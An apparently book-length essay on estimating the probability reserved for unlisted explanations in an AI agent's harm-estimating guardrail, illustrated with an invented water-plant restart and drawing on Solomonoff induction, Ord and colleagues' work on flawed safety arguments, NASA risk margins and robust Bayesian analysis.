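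Linderman and colleagues then let the spread differ between classes and tested several versions on a standard benchmark. The score is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as more novel than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the most flexible version scored 90.6 on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, against 89.8 for the distance method. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, it scored 70.7, against 80.0 for the distance method. A simpler version scored 81.0 there, slightly above the distance method, but scored below it on images that were less like the familiar ones. They attribute the worst results to overfitting, because the flexible version has to estimate many numbers from few examples per class. They also note that there is "no guarantee" that real features follow the bell-shaped clusters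 they assume.

A harm estimator could screen logs in the same way, but a score of 81 means that the model ranks the pair wrongly about one time in five. These scores also don't test whether the reserve is the right size, because the benchmark measures only the order of the images, and raising the concentration raises every image's probability of novelty without changing that order. To choose the concentration, an operator would have to check how often the cases given a 2% chance of being new are new.

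### Counting causes that aren't there

A mixture model has to infer which incidents share a cause, because the incidents are unlabeled. It can do this badly even with unlimited data. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fit a Dirichlet process mixture to data from a single normal distribution, using clusters with the same shape as that distribution. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster goes to zero, when it should go to one.

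The seating rule causes this. There are n ways to move one of n data points out of the main cluster into a cluster of its own. With θ = 1, each of these arrangements has about 1/n of the prior probability of the single cluster, so together they have about as much as the single cluster. Moving one point out reduces the likelihood by a factor of at most about 1.4 in large samples, which isn't enough to eliminate these arrangements. Splitting off two points, three points and so on adds further weight, and the total grows without limit. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison prove that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number for Pitman–Yor mixtures and for many other cluster shapes.

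The model can still predict well. In Miller and Harrison's setting, the estimated distribution of the data as a whole converges to the true distribution because the surplus clusters are tiny. But the harm estimate can be wrong if someone reads the clusters as separate causes, or if the reserve depends on how many clusters there are. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, twenty spurious kinds would raise the plant's reserve from 0.077 to 0.102.

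*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cautions that it is hard to tell how much this inconsistency matters in samples of realistic size, where the choice of concentration may matter more. One remedy, recommended by Miller and Harrison, is to put a prior directly on the number of clusters. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes another, in which a prior on the concentration restores convergence for Dirichlet process mixtures. The guarantee for the first remedy applies when the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed family, but an engineer who doesn't know what an unlisted fault would look like can't be sure that they do.

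### New to the data or outside the model

That condition points to the main objection to using these priors as a catch-all, which is that the model could already express any new cluster before it appeared in the data. In the water plant, the base distribution covers every possible shift in pressure, so it includes a fault that raises the pressure by 3.7 bar even if no such fault has ever occurred. But no setting in the model represents a fault that makes the sensor repeat yesterday's readings, so the probability of that fault is zero and stays zero whatever the data.

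The model might not flag the repeated readings as strange either. If yesterday was normal, each reading fits the cluster for normal operation very well, so the probability of a new kind would fall whatever the real pressure in the pipes was. The image detector has a similar weakness, because it classifies an unfamiliar image as familiar when the image's features fall in the middle of a known class.

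The seating rule on its own doesn't have this problem. An engineer who sorts the reports by hand can recognize a repeating sensor as a new kind and file it as number 61. The rule uses only the counts, so it covers kinds that no one could have described in advance, which was Zabell's point about the panda. The restriction comes from the base distribution, which has to describe new kinds before anyone has seen them. A reserve from the seating rule alone therefore covers more than a reserve from a mixture model, but it has no likelihood or harm probability.

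Engineers can widen the base distribution by adding settings for specific faults, such as repeated readings or two sensors swapped in the wiring. Each addition helps, but engineers can only add explanations they have already thought of. A mixture model therefore needs two reserves of probability. The model calculates the first, which covers new kinds within its base distribution. The second covers explanations that the base distribution can't express, so someone has to set it from outside the model.

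### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious approach is to choose a base distribution so broad that hardly anything lies outside it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed one, the *universal prior*, which includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A program of length L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs get more weight. The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. To predict what comes next, we compare the total weights of the possible continuations.

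Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend universal induction as a formal solution to the problem of induction. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Ockham's preference for simple ones. It would also answer much of the objection to mixture models, because the true process has a prior above zero if a computer can simulate it, whether or not anyone has thought of it. A sensor that repeats yesterday's readings, for example, is easy to program.

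Solomonoff also proved that such a predictor learns. For yes-or-no observations, its expected total squared error over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows nearly 350 completely wrong predictions. That is impressive for an endless series of forecasts, but a single wrong prediction could result in customers receiving badly treated water.

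The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by no more than a fixed number of bits, and with enough data the difference stops mattering. But a difference of 100 bits changes a theory's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰, and there is little data on rare disasters. So the prior still reflects somebody's choice about which explanations are simple.

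The larger difficulty is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. To find the total weight, we would need to know which programs eventually produce the observations. Some take a very long time to do so, and others run forever without producing them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop, and for the same reason none can determine whether a program will ever produce the observations. We can run more programs for longer and add the weight of each one that succeeds. The total rises towards the right answer, but we never know how close it is.

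Rathmanner and Hutter treat the universal prior as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Any approximation has to limit its search. Limiting program length leaves out complicated explanations, and limiting running time leaves out explanations that need a lot of computing. Both limits matter for a water plant, since a program that simulated its control software and pipes in detail would be far too long to find by trying all programs in order. In practice, a person or an AI model has to propose the candidate theories, and the approximation leaves out whatever they fail to propose. The Scientist AI design, whose prior also favours short theories, has the same search problem.

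The weights of the theories found so far don't show how much has been missed. Suppose the best program found has 1,000 bits and reproduces all the plant's logs. If a 900-bit program that is still running would eventually reproduce them too, it should get 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. An operator who stopped the search before the shorter program finished would give nearly all the probability to the 1,000-bit one.

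## Estimating the reserve from the record of past risk assessments

No prior that a computer can use covers every explanation, so someone has to set part of the reserve from outside the model. One way is to count how often models similar to the harm model left out the explanation that turned out to be true. Stanford used the history of science as this kind of track record. For a harm estimator, the record consists of past diagnoses and risk assessments.

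Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water plant's engineers pick 50 old diagnoses at random, investigate each one until they know the cause, and find one case where the true cause wasn't on the list of possible causes written at the time. That gives a reserve of 1/50 = 0.02. The Good–Turing figure is the same, but this count measures what the reserve is supposed to describe, a cause missing from a short list. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.11. The sample also has to be random, because if the engineers reopen only the diagnoses that led to trouble, they will probably find too many incomplete lists.

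### When a safety argument is unsound

Disasters are too rare to count like this. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start instead from the reliability of the argument behind a risk estimate. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is unsound". Then

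P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

This is the reserve formula with P(¬A) for r and P(X | ¬A) for h. Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being unsound, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

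Ord and colleagues cite a study of retractions in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, to show that one in a thousand isn't pessimistic. Journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

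They also separate three ways for an argument to fail:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

In "Probing the Improbable", T means that the background theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. For calculations, the paper suggests a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple steps, based partly on the fact that hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

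Kelvin failed to conceive of an alternative, while the bomb designers' mistake was closer to leaving a familiar cause off the list. P(¬A) also includes calculation errors, which can occur even when no explanation is missing. An engineer could list every possible cause of the slow software and still type 0.0005 instead of 0.005 for the harm from a network fault. P(¬A) is therefore larger than the reserve for missing explanations alone.

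### Two particle colliders

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had to consider whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. According to one analysis, any dangerous strangelets made by cosmic rays colliding in space would end up in stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often this can happen. The analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

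In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe anything. People would find themselves on an intact planet even in a universe where such disasters were common. But their corrected bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original one. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so a high rate of flaws doesn't by itself imply a high risk.

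For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths (an illustrative limit), then the probability that the safety argument is unsound, P(¬A), multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, P(X | ¬A), has to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being unsound, P(X | ¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Raising that figure to 10⁻²⁰ would make no practical difference once we allow any realistic chance of error.

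Mangano and Steven Giddings wrote a safety analysis that shows how to reduce that chance. They first argue that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, cosmic rays would make them too. The collider's black holes could then be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes could lose electric charge quickly, which seems incompatible with their not evaporating. If both arguments fail, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars show that any such black hole would grow very slowly. Each argument covers part of the uncertainty left by the others, provided they don't share a mistake.

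One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This reply works for a collider but less well for the water plant, where the listed causes have an average harm of 0.00104 and an unlisted cause could easily be as harmless as a memory leak, at 0.0001.

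Readers can also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the weighted average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that estimate.

### Margins for risks left out of the model

Nuclear engineers assess rare accidents with *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which they list the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and add up their probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for what such a list may omit. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) treats it separately from uncertainty about a model's form or its input values. An NRC draft applied the term both to phenomena that nobody has recognized and to factors that engineers know about but have no agreed way to model.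 The guidance lists monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with completeness uncertainty.

NASA staff and consultants tried to estimate how much risk such assessments leave out. Project managers routinely keep reserves of money and mass, but safety policies in the space and nuclear industries hadn't required a reserve for accident probabilities. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett proposed one in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, based on the ratio of a new system's total risk to the risk its analysts knew about.

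For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and his co-authors used a late risk model that included the lessons of both fatal accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Other analysts had already adjusted the model to the design of each past flight. To estimate the known risk, Benjamin and his co-authors ran it as if the accidents hadn't happened, replacing the probabilities of a rocket motor failure and of debris strikes with the much lower values assessed after the design changes. The total risk was about five times the known risk before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times by the 87th. These ratios apply only if analysts at the time would have done a detailed assessment. An actual estimate from 1982, based on engineering judgment, put the chance of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while the model with the lessons of both accidents gives about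 1 in 12 for the first flight.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues compared this with the record to the end of 2012, which had three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate. Of these, they count only Fukushima as a known risk. With only three accidents, a 95% Poisson interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted one runs from about 0.8 to 12. The prediction was also for American reactors, and Chernobyl and Fukushima happened elsewhere.

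Most early launch vehicles had no risk assessment to compare with, so researchers inferred the known risk from how failure rates fell over time. This gave ratios of about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, 3 for the American Atlas, and 1 for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Other methods of analyzing the same launches give quite different initial failure rates.

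Their guidelines express the margin as the extra risk divided by the known risk, so each margin is one less than the corresponding ratio above. The last column applies each margin to the plant's listed average of 0.00104.

| Margin | Main conditions | Estimated harm from the restart (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0.0010 |
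| About 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety first | 0.0021 |
| About 2 | Some time pressure, with either new technology or cost ranked level with safety | 0.0031 |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety | 0.0052 |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, schedule well ahead of safety | 0.0104 |

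With a margin of 4, the guardrail would narrowly block the restart, since its threshold is 0.005. A reserve of 0.02 gives the same estimate if the probability of harm from an unlisted cause is about 0.21. The margin conveniently combines the two unknowns in the reserve formula, but an operator can't work out either of them from it.

It also covers risks that people knew about but misjudged. Before the two Shuttle accidents, engineers knew that cold could make the rocket seals fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. In a harm estimator, these would be explicit hypotheses with the wrong numbers, and changing the catch-all would not correct them.

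### Multiplying or adding

A NASA margin multiplies the known risk, whereas Ord's formula adds a term that needn't shrink when the known risk does. The two methods can give similar answers for the water plant, but they differ widely when an estimate is very low. A margin of 4 raises an estimate of one in a billion to five in a billion, while Ord's example raises it to one in a million.

Benjamin and colleagues defend multiplication by arguing that safety improvements usually protect against unknown risks as well as known ones. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if a fix targets only one accident scenario.

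A diagnosis can easily be that narrow. Suppose an engineer compares the pump settings with a backup and rules out corruption. The average harm over the two remaining causes falls to about 0.00055. With a margin of 4, the estimate falls from 0.0052 to 0.0027, so the guardrail allows the restart. But the margin has fallen by nearly half, although the engineer has learned nothing reassuring about unlisted causes. Ruling out a listed cause should, if anything, make an unlisted one slightly more probable. So I think a harm estimator should add its reserve, and multiply only when a safeguard, such as a backup supply of clean water, would work whatever the cause.

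### Why "all other problems" gets too little

Without a record, the simplest way to estimate the reserve is to show an engineer the list of causes and ask how likely it is that the cause is something else. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, that shows why this works badly. The researchers gave college students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 saw six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Two smaller groups each saw a diagram with three of the named branches missing. The researchers warned every group that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

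People moved only a fraction of the omitted problems' share to "all other problems", but they would have moved all of it if they had noticed the omissions.

| Group | Branches removed | Share "other" should have had | Share it got | Part of the missing share that moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.468 | 0.140 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.611 | 0.227 | 28% |
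| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.441 | 0.215 | 41% |

The "should" figures come from the answers of people who saw the full diagram (93 students, and 13 mechanics for the last row), not from real breakdowns. So the experiment shows that people's answers depend on the diagram, but not which answers are right. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved a larger part of the missing share, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

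The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking a hypothesis into its parts, which they call *unpacking*, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. An engineer would probably assign a higher probability to "a failing disk, a wrong clock setting or any other cause" than to "any other cause", although both cover the same possibilities.

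Unpacking the catch-all can therefore counteract the bias, but nobody knows when to stop, and a long list of vivid examples could push the reserve too high. Tversky and Koehler found the distortion stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, but it also appeared in the car experiment, which asked for frequencies. A count of past omissions is a better starting point than asking for either.

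### Which record to use

The estimate depends on which past cases are included. Delta suggests no margin for unknown risks, while Molniya and Soyuz suggest a margin of 9. An operator who chooses the cases after seeing the results can justify almost any reserve, so the operator should choose them beforehand, based on features such as new technology and time pressure. If several classes of cases seem equally suitable, the operator can check whether the guardrail's decision changes from one to another.

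Every such record also depends on which failures came to light. The MEDLINE estimates suggest that greater scrutiny would multiply the retraction rate by about 16 to 160. An omitted cause that has never produced an accident does not appear in accident statistics, which makes the omission rate look too low. But analysts tend to study systems that failed spectacularly, and those may have had worse risk assessments than most. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Investigating a random sample of harmless incidents, as in the 50 plant diagnoses, avoids much of the problem.

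Expert judgment can't easily fill the gaps in the record. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an expert who calls a list of failures complete is probably relying on experience of what similar lists tend to omit. Acquiring that skill requires many similar cases and reliable feedback about them. Strigini asks whether someone with a good record on electro-mechanical equipment is still trustworthy on software. The same doubt applies to using a ratio estimated from rockets for AI agents.

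*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes a more permissive view of rough evidence. It compares AI with the decision to launch Challenger and considers the objection that only the Shuttle engineers had objective probabilities. It replies that the difference is one of degree, because the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to extract contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments. This is a good reason not to set the reserve to zero for lack of data, but it doesn't support any particular number.

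NASA's margins are hard to apply directly to AI agents. Benjamin and colleagues restrict them to systems whose known risk comes from a full assessment and agrees with experience of similar systems. A new AI agent that controls several connected systems may have neither a full assessment nor similar systems to compare it with. Benjamin and colleagues' list of aggravating conditions still seems relevant, since AI developers also work with new technology, under time pressure, and at scales beyond their experience. These conditions favour a margin towards the upper end of the table, but the margin needed could exceed 9, since the 1982 Shuttle estimate was too low by a factor of at least 80.

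The launch record also shows how quickly a margin can shrink. For the vehicles studied, total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers removed each cause of failure once it had appeared. An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, so its operators could build a record much faster than any space agency. But they would have to investigate the causes of incidents, including harmless ones, and each major change to the model could make part of the record obsolete.

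## How harmful to assume the unrepresented case is

Records of past surprises can suggest a reserve, r, but the estimate of harm also needs h, the probability of harm if none of the listed explanations is true. In the invented water plant, h decides the case. With a reserve of 0.02 and an average harm of 0.00104 over the three listed causes,

P(harm) = 0.98 × 0.00104 + 0.02 × h ≈ 0.0010 + 0.02h

The estimate depends on h, the probability that a restart does harm when the cause is unlisted. It is 0.0010 if h = 0 and 0.021 if h = 1, and it reaches the guardrail's threshold of 0.005 when h is about 0.20.

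### The break-even point

Write a for the listed average and T for the threshold. The value of h at which the guardrail starts to block is

break-even h = a + (T − a) / r

| Reserve | Where the reserve came from (invented data) | Break-even h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0025 | De Morgan's rule | None, since even h = 1 passes |
| 0.02 | Good–Turing, or one incomplete list in 50 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | Near the top of the Good–Turing intervals | 0.10 |
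| 0.08 | Good–Turing for slow-software reports only | 0.05 |

If the reserve is below about 0.004, the restart passes whatever h is, so nobody needs to estimate h. Otherwise, the engineers only need to judge whether h, the chance that a restart would cause harm if the cause is one they haven't thought of, is above or below the break-even point of one in five, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

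### Borrowing the average of the listed causes

The least demanding choice is to set h equal to the listed average, 0.00104. The estimate is then 0.00104 for every value of r, so the reserve has no effect. An operator who leaves out the catch-all gets the same number, so leaving it out amounts to assuming that unlisted causes are, on average, exactly as harmful as listed ones.

Using the listed causes' average for h assumes that they are a fair sample of all causes, but engineers think first of common faults, which the plant has had years to make safe. The average also weights each cause by its probability, so using it treats nine in ten unlisted causes as no more harmful than a memory leak. Weighting the three listed causes equally instead gives an h of 0.018 and raises the estimate to 0.0014.

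DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that people don't come across hypotheses at random. A bias towards action brings to mind hypotheses that make acting look good, and some kinds of risk aversion bring to mind ones that make it look bad. An engineer who wants the plant's software running properly again may think mostly of causes that a restart would fix, while someone who has just been through a bad outage may think mostly of those it would make worse.

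### Assuming the worst

Setting h to 1 can't understate the probability of harm for a given reserve, and it works well when the worst case is bounded and tolerable. *Applying Bayes to an incompletely specified sample space* gives the example of Amy, who holds an investment with a possible security bug. She thinks it has a 70% chance of rising to about $20, a 25% chance of falling to about $4, and a 5% chance of "???". She can't lose more than she has invested, so "???" is worth at least zero, and the investment is worth at least 0.70 × $20 + 0.25 × $4 = $15. If the market price is below $15, she can keep it without knowing what "???" contains.

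Assuming the worst case gives the restart an estimate of 0.021, about four times the guardrail's threshold of 0.005. But the same assumption would give every other action, even reading a log file, an estimate of at least 0.02, so the guardrail would block everything the agent proposed. Leaving the slow software running is risky too. If the worst case applies equally to restarting and waiting, it adds 0.02 to both estimates, and the comparison between them again depends only on the listed causes.

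The worst case also limits only the probability of harm, not its size. *Monochrome swans* (Quiggin, 2014) suggests avoiding poorly understood hazards because nobody can bound the loss in advance. Amy's loss had a bound, but for the plant, h = 1 means only that badly treated water is certain to reach customers. It does not limit how many people drink it or how ill they become.

### Counting past surprises

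The plant's own record gives a figure between these extremes. Each of the 60 kinds of incident in the file was new when it first occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of those 60 first occurrences led to badly treated water. Then h is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.0030, so the restart passes.

Six events are few, so a cautious operator might prefer an upper confidence limit to the simple rate. The exact binomial method sets this limit at the value of h that would give a chosen probability of six or fewer harmful cases out of 60. That probability is 5% for a one-sided 95% limit and 2.5% for the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% between its two ends.

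| Figure used for h (invented data) | h | Estimated harm | Guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rate, 6/60 | 0.100 | 0.0030 | Allows |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | 0.188 | 0.0048 | Allows |
| Two-sided 95% upper limit | 0.205 | 0.0051 | Blocks |

Both limits are labelled "95%", but only one permits the restart. The choice between them is a statistical convention and doesn't depend on the water, so an operator should make it before seeing the result.

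A strict Bayesian would use the average value of h rather than either limit, because that is what the formula uses. With a uniform prior, the average is (6 + 1)/(60 + 2), or 0.113, which gives an estimate of 0.0033. Using an upper limit adds a safety margin, which may be a good idea, but it is clearer to make the margin explicit by lowering the threshold.

First occurrences are a sensible group to count because staff had no explanation for them at the time. But the count includes many incidents in which nobody restarted anything. Suppose someone restarted the software in 20 of the 60 incidents, and one of those restarts did harm. Those 20 incidents are more relevant, and they lower the best guess for h to 0.05. But they also raise the one-sided upper limit to 0.216, which would block the restart.

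Misfiled reports make the reserve too low and can also make h too high. The second error occurs because harmless new faults recorded as memory leaks aren't counted as harmless surprises. The low reserve reduces the product r × h, while the high h increases it.

### A range instead of a number

An operator who doesn't trust any single figure can let h be anything from 0 to 1 and report both ends of the resulting estimate. *Robust Bayesian analysis*, the study of how much conclusions change when the prior changes, has a standard model for this, the *ε-contaminated class*. It is the set of all distributions of the form

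(1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × Q

P₀ is the distribution from the model, ε is a small fixed weight, and Q can be any distribution. According to *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019), the statistician James Berger and others developed the approach for priors in the 1980s, using various restrictions on Q.

The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. As *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) notes, each determines the other, because the upper probability of harm is one minus the lower probability of no harm. To find them, we need to check only the extreme cases in which Q puts all its weight on a single outcome, since every other member of the class is a mixture of these, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013)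 explains. If Q never leads to harm, we get the lower probability. If it always does, we get the upper one:

lower P(harm) = (1 − ε) × P₀(harm)

upper P(harm) = (1 − ε) × P₀(harm) + ε

Here ε is the reserve, and Q stands for whatever the catch-all contains. With ε = 0.02 and P₀(harm) = 0.00104, the probability of harm ranges from 0.0010 to 0.021, as before.

Q has to be added to the model to represent a missing explanation. In 1991, Gelfand and Dey studied a different class, *geometric contamination*, which multiplies a power of the model's distribution by a power of Q. Any explanation with probability zero in the model then stays at zero.

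### How evidence can widen the range

A lemma that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1973, restated in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015), gives the range after new evidence. Let a now be the listed average harm after updating on the evidence. Suppose an unlisted cause could have made the evidence certain, whether or not a restart would then do harm. With L again as the average likelihood over the list, let k = ε / [(1 − ε) × L]. Then

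lower P(harm) = a / (1 + k)

upper P(harm) = (a + k) / (1 + k)

For the strange pressure reading in the water plant, k is about 17, and the formulas reproduce the earlier range of 0.0003 to 0.95. This single reading increased the width of the range from 0.02 to about 0.95, so it now covers nearly every possible value.

An ordinary reading would also widen the range, but by less. For each possible reading, the set contains a Q that gives it a likelihood of one, and the upper probability uses that Q. No single Q could do this for every reading. The range therefore widens unless the listed causes already made the reading certain. Statisticians call it *dilation* when a range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be, and *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) describes it as a form of instability in Bayesian inference.

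If the engineers trust the record of first occurrences, they can restrict Q by limiting h to the record's two-sided 95% interval, 0.038 to 0.205. The estimate before the strange reading is then between 0.0018 and 0.0051. This is much narrower than the unrestricted range of 0.0010 to 0.021, but it still includes the threshold.

In the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 theory of *imprecise probability*, such a range can itself be the belief, with no single correct number inside it. Robust Bayesians often treat the range instead as uncertainty about which single prior is right. Walley interpreted the ends of the range as prices. If a ticket pays $1,000 when the restart does harm, someone whose range is 0.0010 to 0.021 would buy it for up to about $1, sell it for no less than about $21, and do neither at prices in between. In Walley's terms, ε-contamination mixes a precise model with a *vacuous*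 one, which gives every uncertain event a range from 0 to 1.

A range shows how uncertain h is, but it doesn't settle whether the plant should restart the software. That decision also requires a rule for choosing with a range of probabilities, and some of these rules are much more cautious than others.

### Why h depends on the action

The reserve is the probability that an unlisted cause is slowing the software, so it is the same whatever the agent proposes to do. The probability of harm, h, also depends on the action. An unlisted fault has fewer ways to spoil the water during a restart if staff first switch the pumps to manual control, and many more ways to spoil it if the agent instead rewrites the pump settings at every site overnight.

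Suppose h is 0.02 for a restart under manual control, 0.10 for an ordinary restart, and 0.50 for rewriting the settings (all invented figures). With a reserve of 0.02, the catch-all adds 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.01 to the three estimates. The 0.01 added for the rewrite is twice the threshold, even before we count any listed cause. A guardrail that used one h for all actions would be too strict about the restart under manual control or too lenient about the rewrite.

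In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson suggest two signs that a decision may depend on something nobody has thought of. These are novelty, where the action is unprecedented or changes what we will experience, and complexity. In both cases we can judge from experience, since we learn which kinds of situation have surprised us.

Familiarity with an action can make it unnecessary to estimate r and h separately. If the plant had restarted this software 600 times in similar conditions without harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm per restart would be just under 0.005, whatever the causes were. But this record provides little evidence about h. If the cause was unlisted in 2% of those restarts, only about 12 of them tested h. The record supports another ordinary restart, but not an action that is dangerous mainly when the cause is unlisted.

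Reversibility matters because it gives people time to respond to a surprise. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, treat the Precautionary Principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. In its simplest form, the principle would always favour the status quo. *Climate Change* reports that Grant and Quiggin find that form too strong, because many projects have a fallback option that limits the loss. A pilot project, for example, can reveal hazards without exposing anyone to the full loss. The plant could store treated water in a tank and test it before release. A restart might still disturb the treatment, but bad water would be less likely to reach customers, so h would fall.

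### Putting a value on what nobody can describe

Steele and Stefánsson think we routinely judge how bad an outcome would be without being able to describe it. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work, for example, can allow for "some unusual road incident" without first separating collisions from swooping magpies. They use the term *subjective catch-all* for a similarly vague proposition, which stands for the possibilities that a person suspects they are missing and might later be able to describe. They argue that it can have a probability and a value like any other proposition.

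The main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might prefer the plan under every listed outcome and still reject it, because if the catch-all is probable enough and bad enough, the plan's expected value falls below that of doing nothing. The policy-maker can judge how probable and how bad the catch-all is from the past, since the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often disrupted natural and social systems.

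We can also work backwards from such a choice to h. Suppose an engineer accepts the plant's figures, its 0.005 threshold and its reserve of 0.02. The engineer would approve the restart if the cause were certainly one of the three listed, but refuses it as things stand, and so implicitly puts h at about 0.20 or more. If the engineer finds that figure too high on reflection, the refusal needs another reason.

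The philosopher L. A. Paul is more sceptical, arguing that people can't properly evaluate experiences unlike any they have had and can only go on how much they value discovery itself. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø likewise interpret the value of a catch-all as how much someone generally likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people compare going to a film festival with staying at home even though part of the festival's appeal is films they have never heard of. People can learn something about the next festival from past ones. For a harm estimator, a general liking for surprises is the wrong basis for h, and the plant's 60 first occurrences are a much better one.

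Steele and Stefánsson also defend a consistency requirement. If you predict that greater awareness alone would reverse your preference between two actions, you should reverse it now. Otherwise you might pay to restrict your own choice later, when you will be better informed. They defend a similar rule for probabilities, which constrains h. Suppose the engineers expect that if they ever identified the unlisted cause, there would be a 50% chance that it was as harmless as a memory leak (a 0.0001 probability of harm), a 40% chance that it was as dangerous as corrupted settings (0.05), and a 10% chance that it made harm 80% probable. The weighted average is 0.10, so h should be 0.10 today. The rule keeps the engineers' figures consistent, but they still need some other way to estimate the 50%, 40% and 10% chances.

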